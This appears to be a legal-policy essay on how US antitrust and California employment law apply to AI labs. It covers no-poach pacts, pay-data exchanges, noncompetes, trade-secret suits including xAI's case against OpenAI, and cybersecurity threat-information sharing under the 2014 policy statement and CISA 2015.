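### What a pact could cost

Suppose two labs employ 3,000 researchers between them and keep a no-poach pact for three years. Without the pact, each researcher would have earned a salary of $400,000 a year, plus stock worth $600,000. Assume the pact cuts salaries by 5.6%, which is Gibson's estimate, and stock by 10%, which is far below what he found. These numbers are illustrative, and in a real case an expert on each side would dispute all of them.

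| | Salary only | Salary and stock |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per researcher per year | $22,400 | $82,400 |
| Total loss over three years | $202 million | $742 million |
| After trebling | $605 million | $2.2 billion |
| A settlement at 14% of the total loss | $29 million | $105 million |

If the pact covered only the 300 people on the two safety teams, the salary loss would be about $20 million, or $60 million after trebling. But the labs might owe more, because other researchers on the same pay scale could argue, as the Silicon Valley employees did, that the pact held down their pay too.

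The last row assumes that researchers would recover the same share of their losses as the Silicon Valley employees did. The labs would then save $202 million in salaries and pay $29 million to settle, which suggests that private lawsuits may not deter these pacts. Gibson raises the same doubt about the original case. A lab that considered only money, and ignored the chance of losing at trial, might take the risk. Its executives might be more reluctant because they could go to prison.

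No lawsuit or agency complaint made public by early December 2026 appears to accuse AI labs of agreeing not to hire each other's researchers. Subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, but *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the claim is about slowing AI development. Public evidence suggests that the labs compete for researchers. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such competition doesn't rule out a secret agreement. Google and Apple were also visibly competing hard in 2007, and the pacts between them stayed secret until a whistleblower came forward.

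## What the agencies say about hiring and sharing pay data

In October 2016, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidance for human resources staff, who make job offers and are often the first to see an illegal agreement between employers. The Justice Department warned at the same time that it would prosecute no-poach and wage-fixing agreements. It reasoned that these agreements eliminate competition in the same way as price fixing, which it had long treated as a crime. Davis Polk (2016) explained that the agencies also made clear that they consider companies competitors if they hire the same people, whatever they sell.

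### The 2025 guidelines

On January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration, the Justice Department and FTC replaced that guidance with the *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025). The new guidelines cover more practices and are stricter about sharing pay data.

The agencies judge no-poach agreements by substance rather than form, so a ban on cold calls counts, and so does a promise to ask permission before making an offer. The agreement is illegal even if the companies never carry it out. In a footnote citing *Aya*, the agencies accept that ancillary restraints may need a fuller analysis. They also point out that a federal statute protects employees and contractors who report a no-poach agreement. A lab could not lawfully fire a recruiter for reporting a "do not call" list to the Justice Department.

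Employers that exchange pay data may break the law if the exchange harms competition or is likely to, even if they didn't intend harm. This also applies to exchanges through a consultant or through software, including software that only recommends pay and lets each employer ignore the recommendation. A joint project does not make such an exchange safe, so two labs that test each other's models may still break the law if they compare what they pay the testers.

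The 2016 guidance described a lawful way to exchange pay data, in which a neutral third party would collect fairly old figures from enough employers to hide which employer supplied each figure. The 2025 guidance omits this description, and Analysis Group lists closer scrutiny of third-party exchanges among the new guidance's main changes.

The agencies are less definite about the terms an employer sets for its own workers. They say noncompetes can violate antitrust law because they keep workers from joining competing employers and may stop them from founding new ones. Nondisclosure agreements can have the same effect if they are too broad, and the agencies give the example of a ban on disclosing anything "usable in" an industry. A lab can protect its model weights and unpublished training methods, but a clause covering everything an employee had learned about machine learning would leave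 them with little to offer another lab. A nondisclosure agreement can also break federal law if its wording suggests that the employer could sue people for reporting violations to the authorities, which is relevant to labs whose researchers worry about safety.

Training repayment terms, which require workers to pay back the cost of their training if they leave, may be unlawful if they keep people from taking another job. If a lab spent $60,000 training a new hire who left after a month, it could probably ask for part of that back. It would have more trouble defending a demand for the full amount after three years, when the employee's work had long since repaid the cost.

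The guidelines do not bind courts. The agencies state that the guidelines have no force of law and do not limit the agencies' own freedom to act. Whether a lab followed them therefore does not by itself decide a lawsuit. Courts have not always agreed with the agencies. According to the guidelines, a no-poach agreement can be illegal even if it allows some hiring. Yet in *Patel*, the aerospace prosecution, the judge acquitted the defendants largely because so much hiring had continued.

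### Whether the guidelines still stand

The FTC approved the guidelines by three votes to two. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, objected to the timing of the guidelines but not to their content. Ferguson agreed that antitrust law protects employees and that guidance on the subject is useful, but thought that an outgoing majority should not issue it: "The Biden-Harris FTC has no future." He became chairman the following week.

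Ogletree Deakins' *FTC and DOJ Jointly Issue Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* described the dissent as a sign that the guidelines might not last long. A year later, in January 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reported that the agencies had not formally withdrawn them, but it advised companies to rely more on what the current agencies do than on statements from the Biden years.

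The agencies' current leaders have treated hiring agreements much as their predecessors did. In February 2025 Ferguson ordered the FTC's staff to form a Joint Labor Task Force. *Directive Regarding Labor Markets Task Force* (2025) lists its targets, starting with no-poach and wage-fixing agreements and including noncompetes, fees for leaving a job, and coordination between employers on diversity metrics. The bureaus of competition, consumer protection and economics each supply at least three members, and the policy planning office supplies one. The members meet at least monthly to review every open labor case and report to the chairman each quarter. The task force has no new legal powers, but is meant to make labor cases a priority and get the bureaus to share what they find.

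The FTC has since taken action over a kind of no-hire clause that labs may well have in their contracts. Adamas, a building services contractor, had agreements that stopped other businesses from hiring its workers. Ogletree Deakins reports that the FTC finalized an order against these agreements in February 2026, after two similar orders against other contractors. In December 2025, California's attorney general obtained $500,000 from Packers Sanitation Services, a cleaning company accused of making such agreements with its meatpacking customers. A lab that hires data labelers or security staff through a contractor should check whether the contract bars it from hiring them directly.

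The two administrations differ more on noncompetes. In September 2025 the FTC stopped defending its rule banning most noncompetes and went back to challenging them one employer at a time. Kelse Moen, a co-chair of the task force, said the agency would not "shrink from this fight," according to Mondaq's *FTC Officials Vow to Root Out Anticompetitive Noncompete Agreements*.

New guidance may replace parts of the 2025 text. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors that covers information sharing and labor collaborations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still working on the new guidance.

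### When an exchange of information is itself illegal

If employers exchange pay data to check that everyone is keeping to an agreed wage, the exchange is evidence of wage fixing, which is illegal per se. An agreement to exchange pay data can itself violate Section 1, even if nobody has agreed on wages. Courts judge that agreement under the rule of reason.

The Supreme Court found a violation of this kind in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). Eighteen companies made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States. When a competitor asked, a company would share the latest price it had charged or quoted a particular customer, and it expected the same in return. None had promised to charge any particular price. But a few sellers dominated the market, the boxes were much alike, and buyers chose mainly on price. A company that knew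 its competitor's quote usually matched it, though without that information it might have bid lower to be sure of winning the order.

After that decision, lawyers disagreed about whether every exchange of prices was illegal. The Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978). Wallboard makers had telephoned one another to check whether a competitor had really offered a customer the low price the customer claimed. The Court said that exchanging prices is not illegal per se, since it can make a market more efficient. It said judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that exchanging current prices poses the greatest risk to competition.

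An employer that can't see what others are offering may bid high to be sure of hiring someone. If all employers can see one another's pay, each can offer just enough to hire someone, and a raise attracts fewer people because competitors notice and match it. *Antitrust and Worker Welfare* (Hovenkamp, 2026) traces the cases on salary exchanges back to 1926, when the Supreme Court condemned an agreement among shipowners to limit seamen's wages.

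The leading case on pay data is *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), from the federal appeals court in New York. Fourteen companies with 80 to 90% of the oil and petrochemical industry shared what they paid managers, professionals and technical staff. Their "Job Match Survey", described in LexPlug's *Todd v. Exxon Corp*, used jobs at Chevron as benchmarks and adjusted for the differences when another company's version of a job was larger or smaller, so the salaries were directly comparable. Quimbee's *Todd v. Exxon Corporation* recounts that a consultant, Towers Perrin, analyzed and distributed the data, which the companies used to set salaries.

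The trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, now a Supreme Court justice. Sotomayor held that the complaint described an unlawful exchange in a plausible market. Two facts counted against the companies: the data covered current and future pay, and employees never saw them. PLANSPONSOR's *Salary Data Practices Fuel Antitrust Lawsuit* quotes her explaining that employees could have used the figures to bargain or to find a better-paid job. The decision only let the case continue, and the employees still had to prove that the exchange had lowered their pay. There are far fewer frontier labs than the fourteen companies in this case, so a complaint about a similar survey of AI researchers would start from a more concentrated market.

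### The safety zones and their withdrawal

For three decades companies could avoid most of this uncertainty. In policy statements for the health care industry, issued in 1993 and expanded in 1996, the agencies described exchanges of price and wage information that they would not ordinarily challenge. Lawyers called these "safety zones" and applied them well beyond health care, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, saying they were too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July.

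Companies lost the assurance that an exchange within the safety zone was unlikely to bring a federal case, though the withdrawal did not make any previously legal exchange illegal. American Action Forum complains that companies now have no guidance at all. That is a slight exaggeration, because the 2025 guidelines do cover pay data, but they describe only what employers may not do.

The best recent evidence of what the government will accept is its settlement with Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and sold reports back to them. The trial was due in May 2026, and WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) says it would have been the first federal enforcement trial about information exchange in decades. According to the Justice Department, the reports had given processors "near-total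 visibility into their rivals' operations." Under the proposed terms, which needed a judge's approval, Agri Stats would stop reporting sales prices. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) gives the conditions for its other reports.

| | 1996 safety zone | Agri Stats settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the exchange | A third party | Agri Stats, under a monitoring trustee |
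| Age of the data | More than three months | At least 45 days on average |
| Contributors | At least five, none with more than 25% of any figure | Agri Stats may not reveal who they are or how many |
| Detail | No contributor's data identifiable | Mostly no data on single companies or plants |
| Who may see the results | No condition | Most reports on sale to the public |

The terms in the second column are a compromise with one company over one set of reports. They don't bind private plaintiffs or the states that stayed out of the case, so a lab should not treat them as a new safety zone. The first column is probably still the better starting point for a survey, with publication added because of *Todd*.

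### Offers, surveys and headcounts

If the heads of recruiting at two labs text each other the offers they are making to researchers, the exchange is about as legally risky as one can be, because the figures are current, secret and tied to particular people. It closely resembles the practice in *Container*, and a prosecutor would also treat the texts as evidence of an agreement to fix pay.

A recruiter might call a rival lab for a more innocent reason, to check a candidate's claim that the rival has offered $5 million a year. The wallboard makers in *Gypsum* made similar calls to check their customers' claims, and the Court refused to give such calls a general exemption. The recruiter should ask the candidate for the offer letter instead. Candidates are free to use one lab's offer to negotiate with another, and a lab that learns of a rival's offer this way has not agreed to anything with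 the rival.

A consultant's survey is harder to judge. Suppose five labs employ most of the alignment researchers in the country, and each sends its pay data to a consultant, who reports only averages. If the labs employ equal numbers and the overall average is $1 million, a lab that pays $900,000 can calculate that the other four pay $1,025,000 on average. In a narrow category, such as senior interpretability researchers, there may be only two employers, and each could then calculate the other's average pay exactly.

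Under the old safety zone, this survey would have passed only if the five labs were nearly equal in size. A lab that employed 40% of the researchers would have exceeded the 25% limit. The three-month rule also works poorly for AI researchers, because data old enough to satisfy it can still show current pay. A stock grant made six months ago may still determine what a researcher earns three years from now.

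The consultant could reduce the risk by including other companies that hire the same people, using broad job categories, leaving out next year's pay budgets and publishing the results so researchers can read them. A survey of fifteen employers designed this way would probably survive the rule of reason. The private version with five labs might too, but few lawyers would want to defend it.

Reports on safety staffing carry much less antitrust risk. Suppose the labs agree that each will publish every January how many of its employees worked mainly on safety the previous year. The figures would be old and public and wouldn't include pay, so a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition. Researchers might even gain if a lab embarrassed by its low number hired more of them.

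The labs would take a greater risk if they privately exchanged their hiring plans for each team. These plans reveal how much competition for staff to expect, even though headcounts are not prices. If a lab knew that no competitor would be hiring interpretability researchers before the summer, it could offer the next candidate less.

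## California's ban on noncompetes and what a lab may do alone

A lab that cannot agree with its competitors about hiring might instead ask its own researchers to sign noncompetes, which are promises not to join a competitor. Researchers can at least read a noncompete before signing it, whereas employers often make no-poach agreements with each other in secret. Most states enforce a noncompete if its duration and geographic area are reasonable, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), but California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not.

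### Section 16600 and its exception for selling a business

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The rule dates from 1872 and has no exception for short noncompetes or highly paid workers.

Federal courts nonetheless used to allow "narrow restraints," which closed off only a small part of a person's field. The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008). Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had agreed not to serve or solicit certain clients for a limited time after leaving. When HSBC took over his part of the firm, it offered him a job on condition that he give up his legal claims against Andersen. He refused, Andersen fired him, and HSBC withdrew the offer. Edwards could still have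 worked for other clients, but the court held the restriction void. GMSR's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP*, a summary by the firm that represented him, says a noncompete is void if it restrains an employee in any way from working for another employer.

So a lab could not defend a clause by pointing out that it lasts only three months, or that it covers only one competitor.

The main exception lets someone who sells a business promise the buyer not to compete in the area where the business operated. A founder who sells an AI start-up to a lab can therefore sign a valid noncompete.

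The buyer of a business has to draft the seller's noncompete with care. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) describes a sale with one contract for the stock and another for the seller's new job. The court read the two together and refused to enforce the noncompete in the employment contract, because its purpose was not to protect the goodwill the buyer had paid for. But in a 2022 case, a man had combined his real estate firms into a new company and sold half his interest in it, and the court enforced his promise not to solicit customers.

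The exception for selling a business fits poorly with deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. A founder who moves in such a deal but keeps their shares has not sold a business. If the new employer had the founder promise not to leave for a competitor, a California court would probably treat that promise as an ordinary noncompete and refuse to enforce it.

### Contracts signed in other states

A void noncompete can still keep people in their jobs if they don't know it is void. In 2023 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the legislature that about 45% of businesses in the state still put noncompetes in their employment contracts, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023). The legislature responded with two new sections of law, which took effect in January 2024.

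California's *AB 1076* added Section 16600.1, which makes it unlawful even to include a noncompete in an employment contract. Employers also had until February 14, 2024 to write individually to everyone they had employed under a void noncompete since the start of 2022 and tell them it was void. LexBlog puts the civil penalty at up to $2,500 per violation. A lab with the clause in 2,000 contracts would risk up to $5 million, an amount it might spend on one senior researcher.

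Section 16600.5 applies to a void noncompete no matter where or when the employee signed it. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue. The California Legislature's *SB 699*, which created the section, declares that the freedom to take a job in California outweighs employers' competitive interests, even if the recruit lives in another state.

Suppose a machine-learning engineer at a New York hedge fund has a one-year noncompete and accepts a job at a lab in San Francisco. A California judge would refuse to enforce the noncompete. But the fund could sue in New York first, and a New York judge does not have to apply California law. A year after the section took effect, Fisher Phillips found many lawsuits and several federal decisions on its reach, but no decision yet from a California appeals court.

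A court outside California can still block an employee from taking a job there. Michael Hermalyn left the Boston-based betting company DraftKings to work for its competitor Fanatics in Los Angeles. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), the federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld a ban on his doing competing work anywhere in the United States, including California. A lab that recruits from another state should therefore read the candidate's contract before setting a start date.

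### Recruiting former colleagues

Employment contracts often forbid departing employees, such as a research lead moving to another lab, from recruiting former colleagues. In 1985 a California appeals court accepted such a term in *Loral v. Moyes*, reasoning that the colleagues could still apply for jobs on their own and lost only the chance of being contacted first. The law firm TroyGould (2018) notes that the state supreme court left open in *Edwards* whether such terms are valid.

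The next important case involved the same two companies as the Ninth Circuit's *Aya* decision. Several recruiters left AMN for Aya and began recruiting AMN's travel nurses, despite having promised AMN not to. Gibson Dunn (2018) reports that AMN sued Aya and the recruiters, and that the California Court of Appeal found the promise void under section 16600. According to Justia's *AMN Healthcare, Inc. v. Aya Healthcare Services, Inc* (2018), the court also upheld the trial judge's orders barring AMN from enforcing the promise against any of its former California employees and requiring it to pay the other side's legal fees.

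AMN lost this case in 2018 and won the federal one in 2021 because the two cases involved different kinds of promises. The federal case concerned a promise between companies, which the judges assessed under the rule of reason. The state case concerned a promise workers had made to their employer, and section 16600 did not allow the court to apply the rule of reason to it.

A lab could argue that the state decision covers only people who recruit for a living, since the promise kept AMN's recruiters from doing their jobs. An AI researcher can work without recruiting anyone. But the court also doubted that *Loral* was still good law after *Edwards*, and in *WeRide v. Huang* (2019) a federal judge in California held a similar term void in a dispute between self-driving car companies. A lab would be unwise to rely on such a term. It has a stronger case if the research lead recruits for the new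 employer while still on the lab's payroll, or uses the lab's confidential pay records to decide what to offer.

### No-hire clauses between companies

A company might try to get around section 16600 by having other companies promise not to hire its employees, rather than restricting the employees themselves. VL Systems, a computer consulting firm, tried this with its customers. In 2004 it agreed to help the fitness equipment maker Star Trac move to a new server, a job it expected to take 16 hours. The contract barred Star Trac from hiring any VL Systems employee for the next 12 months. If Star Trac hired one anyway, it would owe 60% of that person's annual pay.

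VL Systems hired an engineer named David Rohnow after the Star Trac project was done, so he had never worked on it. Less than six months later, he answered Star Trac's online advertisement and got the job. VL Systems billed Star Trac $60,000, and a trial judge awarded it $28,500.

In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), the California Court of Appeal reversed the award. VL Systems had argued that Star Trac remained free to hire Rohnow as long as it paid. The court replied that few companies would choose an applicant who cost an extra $60,000. It also adopted a principle from a Wisconsin case that an employer may not do indirectly what the law forbids it to do directly. But the court limited its ruling to this clause, and suggested in a footnote that one covering only the solicitation of employees who had actually worked for the client "might pass muster."

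The 2024 amendments strengthened the workers' position because section 16600 now expressly covers contracts that the restrained person never signed, though LexBlog calls the reach of that provision "not entirely clear."

Part of the uncertainty comes from a state supreme court decision that is more lenient toward business contracts. Two small biotechnology companies, Ixchel and Forward, were developing a drug for a rare nerve disease. Biogen, a larger company, then agreed to pay Forward $1.25 billion to settle a patent dispute and license its patents. In return, Forward had to stop developing any drug with the same active ingredient, so it ended its work with Ixchel. Ixchel sued Biogen, arguing that section 16600 voided Forward's promise whether or not it was reasonable.

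The court disagreed. In *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.*, Liu (2020) reviewed more than a century of cases and found that judges had been strict about noncompetes that followed the end of a job or the sale of a business interest, but had usually asked whether other restraints between businesses were reasonable. A literal reading of the statute would have put franchises and exclusive supply contracts in doubt, although these often help competition. The court therefore applied the rule of reason, as it does under the Cartwright Act, and expressed no view on whether Biogen's contract would pass.

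*Ixchel* helps two labs that want a joint safety project with some exclusive terms. If they spend a year building a tool that detects deception in models, and each promises not to build a similar tool with anyone else during that year, Section 16600 does not automatically void the promise. But the decision offers no support to labs that want to restrict output. It cites an 1892 ruling against dynamite makers who had agreed to fix prices and limit production, an agreement the court thought too obviously bad to need argument.

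The decision also leaves open whether a no-hire clause between labs counts as a business restraint or a noncompete. The labs would argue that it is a contract between businesses, so a judge must weigh its benefits. A researcher would answer that it has the same effect as a noncompete, and that three years after *Ixchel* the legislature extended the statute to people who had not signed the contract restraining them. The researcher probably has the better argument if the clause bans hiring altogether.

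The clause in the earlier cyberattack-testing example is safer because it covers only the people on the project and still lets them answer a public job advertisement. The judges in *VL Systems* said in a footnote that something close to this might be acceptable, but the footnote doesn't guarantee that a court would accept such a clause.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets

A lab can also make its researchers promise to keep its secrets, and the promise can outlast the job.

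California judges look at what a confidentiality agreement does in practice. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a trader at a quantitative investment firm had agreed to keep secret anything usable in securities trading. An appeals court held the terms void because they would have effectively barred him from his profession for life. Confidentiality agreements must also allow whistleblowing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks when they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

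If someone takes a lab's trade secrets, the lab can sue under state or federal trade secret law. It has to show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the lab took reasonable steps to protect it, and that someone improperly acquired, used or disclosed it. The lab can ask for damages and a court order to return the files.

Under a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, courts in some states let employers stop a person from starting a new job before any secret gets out. The doctrine assumes that someone who does similar work for a direct competitor cannot avoid using what they know. It would be very useful to AI labs, because a researcher who remembers which training runs failed cannot easily forget it when planning the next one.

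California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (2002), which FindLaw describes as the first published California decision on the doctrine. Douglas Whyte, a senior sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, left for one of its main competitors. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law* says he attended key meetings at Schlage after accepting the new job and before telling anyone he was leaving. According to Proskauer, Whyte knew real trade secrets, but Schlage could not prove he had misused them or threatened to. The court thought an order against him would amount to an "after-the-fact" noncompete that he had never agreed to.

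Judges elsewhere have similarly reasoned that an employer who wanted protection from a former employee should have put it in the contract. Shoemaker (2025), in *How the FTC Ban on Noncompetes Will Impact Use of the Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine*, argued that some judges might therefore turn to the doctrine if a national ban on noncompetes took that option away. California's experience suggests otherwise, because its employers could never rely on a noncompete and its courts still refused to impose one through the doctrine.

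A lab cannot avoid *Whyte* by suing under federal law. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not forbid someone to take a job, and may restrict their work there only on evidence of threatened misuse of trade secrets, not merely because of what they know.

### The xAI suits

Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, tested these limits after several of its employees left for OpenAI. In August 2025 it sued one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before leaving. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for a competitor. The order was compatible with *Whyte* because xAI based its request on the alleged copying of particular files, not just on what Li remembered.

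xAI sued OpenAI itself that September, and this case went badly. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts that the original complaint alleged broad theft of confidential information, including source code, by employees who had moved. Lin dismissed an earlier version in February 2026. xAI tried again with a claim centered on Li, and on June 15 she dismissed that too, this time without a chance to revise it. xAI had not shown that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew that Li might have done so. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the claim failed because xAI did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used the information.

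The ruling means that a lab cannot sue a competitor just for hiring someone who may have taken files, but it did not clear Li of taking anything. The hiring lab can strengthen its defense by telling recruits in writing to bring nothing with them and by keeping its interviewers from asking about a competitor's unpublished work.

The self-driving car company Waymo had much better evidence against Uber. Waymo alleged that its engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up, which Uber soon bought. In 2017 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Uber to keep him from working on the laser sensors in dispute, and in 2018 Uber settled for stock worth about $245 million. California's ban on noncompetes did not protect him once there was strong evidence that he had downloaded the files.

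### Pay, fixed terms and notice

A lab can pay researchers to stay, for example with stock paid out over four years, but it may not punish those who join a competitor by taking back what they have already earned. In 1965 the California Supreme Court voided a contract term that took away a retired employee's pension because he went to work for a competitor.

Bonuses paid in advance are riskier because, since January 2026, California has restricted contract terms that make workers repay money when they leave, with an exception for some signing bonuses. Vaquill reports that the governor approved an amended version in September 2026, which covers contracts signed from January 2027 and forbids terms that make a worker pay a debt, penalty or fee if the job ends. A lab that wants to pay a researcher $2 million up front and recover it if they leave within a year should have a lawyer check the terms,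 or it could pay the bonus at the end of the year instead.

Most American employees work at will, meaning they can leave at any time. As Liu reaffirmed in *Ixchel*, a competitor may offer them more unless it uses independently unlawful means. A fixed-term contract gives the employer more protection. In 2021, according to Seyfarth Shaw, a California appeals court upheld an order against a company that had solicited executives on fixed-term contracts. A lab could hire a researcher for two years and hold a competitor responsible for luring them away after one, but the lab would also have to employ the researcher for the full two years.

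A lab can offer researchers several months' pay to give notice and stay on without access to new work. Because they remain employees during that time, the lab may generally forbid them to work for a competitor. If a researcher refuses and quits, a judge will not order them to keep working for the lab. A clause that kept the researcher from starting elsewhere after quitting would probably be void even if the lab paid their full salary, since section 16600 has no exception for paid noncompetes. Google DeepMind has more freedom with its staff in Britain, where courts can enforce a noncompete.

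Each lab must choose these terms by itself. If two labs agreed that both would require three months' notice, a plaintiff could challenge that under Section 1 as an agreement about the terms of employment.

### What remains of the national ban

In April 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have brought the rest of the country closer to California's approach by banning nearly all new noncompetes and voiding most existing ones. That August, in *Ryan LLC v. FTC*, a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down nationwide before it took effect. The judge held that Congress had not given the FTC power to make such a rule, and that the agency had not justified so broad a ban. The FTC appealed but dropped the appeal in September 2025.

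The day before it dropped the appeal, the FTC announced a Section 5 case against Gateway Services, a pet cremation company that had barred almost all its workers from the industry for a year after they left. A noncompete for a few senior AI researchers would be a less obvious target. Private plaintiffs can sue under Section 1 because a noncompete is an agreement, but they have to prove harm to competition across a market, which one employer's contracts rarely cause. State law still determines whether most researchers can leave for a competitor.

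### Whether mobile researchers make AI safer

A researcher who changes labs may know how to train a stronger model, where the old lab's security is weak, and which methods for catching dangerous behavior have failed. Knowing about the failed methods would probably make the new lab safer. The training knowledge could speed up the race between labs, and the security knowledge would be dangerous if an attacker got it.

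The classic case for letting employees move freely between companies is the law professor Ronald Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), which set out to explain why Silicon Valley had overtaken Route 128, the technology corridor outside Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, had pointed to the Valley's culture of job-hopping. Gilson argued that the law had made this culture possible. Engineers who change jobs take unwritten know-how with them, and other companies build on it. Any one company would rather keep its own people while hiring everyone else's. Massachusetts companies could try to do that with noncompetes, but a statute from 1872 kept California companies from doing the same, so know-how kept spreading there and new companies kept forming.

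Later studies support parts of this. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in other technology clusters. Rates were also high elsewhere in California, which suggests that the law matters, but they were not unusually high in other industries, which suggests that other factors matter too. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) studied Michigan's repeal of its ban on noncompetes in 1985, which was apparently unintentional. Michigan inventors then became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in comparable states. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared states that changed their laws at different times. It found that when a state made noncompetes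 easier to enforce, patenting fell by 16 to 19% over the following decade.

Gilson's original comparison is weaker evidence, because two regions differ in many ways besides their noncompete laws. Barnett and Sichelman (2020) make this objection in *The Case for Noncompetes* and argue that noncompetes can encourage employers to invest in training and research. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, because a company that cannot keep its inventors may patent ideas it would otherwise have kept secret. Even so, the studies of legal changes make it fairly likely that noncompetes slow innovation overall.

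None of these studies measured safety, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could use the findings to argue for noncompetes. But noncompetes would also bind safety researchers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within the month. Under a one-year noncompete, he would have had to stay at OpenAI or leave the field for a year. Researchers who can easily go elsewhere have more influence over how their employer treats safety.

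Noncompetes would also do little to stop the worst security risk, a person selling a model's weights to a foreign government. Someone willing to do that will not be deterred by a promise not to join a competitor. Limits on who can copy the weights would help far more, and a lab can impose them without anyone's agreement. The security argument for noncompetes is stronger for honest researchers, because much of what they know would be out of date after a year's delay. The delay would also slow the spread of what they know about safety, though a lab can publish that part itself.

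## Sharing information about attacks, model theft and dangerous capabilities

A lab guarding its model weights may not recognize an attacker who has already broken into a competitor. If the competitor shares the network address the attacker used and the flaw they exploited, the lab can quickly protect itself against the same attack. Sharing these details carries much less antitrust risk than sharing pay data, because they do not help a company decide what to charge, what to pay or when to release a product.

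### The 2014 policy statement

Some companies hesitated to share even cybersecurity information because their lawyers had warned them about exchanging information with competitors. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure them with the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. The agencies said they would apply the rule of reason and expected properly designed sharing to pass. When companies share such data, it is nearly always to protect their networks, and the data is technical. A threat signature, for example, is a string of data that identifies a specific piece of malware.

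The Justice Department had reviewed only one arrangement of this kind. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for energy companies, proposed that the companies exchange best practices and information about weaknesses in their systems, without discussing equipment prices or recommending vendors. They might later also share reports of attacks in progress. The department said in a business review letter that it did not intend to challenge the plan, relying on the institute's ban on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation. AI labs would find it hard to avoid discussing future innovation, since a dangerous capability often first appears in an unreleased model.

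The agencies left the 2014 statement in place when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, noted in comments to them. But the statement takes much of its analysis from those guidelines, and it never bound states or private plaintiffs. The institute also argues that the statement's examples do not adequately cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or data poisoning (tampering with training data). The agencies' reasoning still applies, though, because a jailbreak prompt, like a virus signature, is technical and reveals little about prices.

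### The 2015 Act and its lapses

Congress gave companies firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. Before sharing information, they must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

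Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security flaw, a way of defeating a security control, an attacker's probing of a system, or the harm from an attack, including what the attacker took.

Under other provisions, which follow the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* section, the Act does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning." But a court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over sharing that follows the Act's rules, and the Act overrides state laws that restrict such sharing.

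But Congress has let the Act expire twice. It first lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, after which it lapsed again for several days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). President Trump signed another renewal on February 3, retroactive to the first expiry, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. A stopgap funding bill then moved the end date to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

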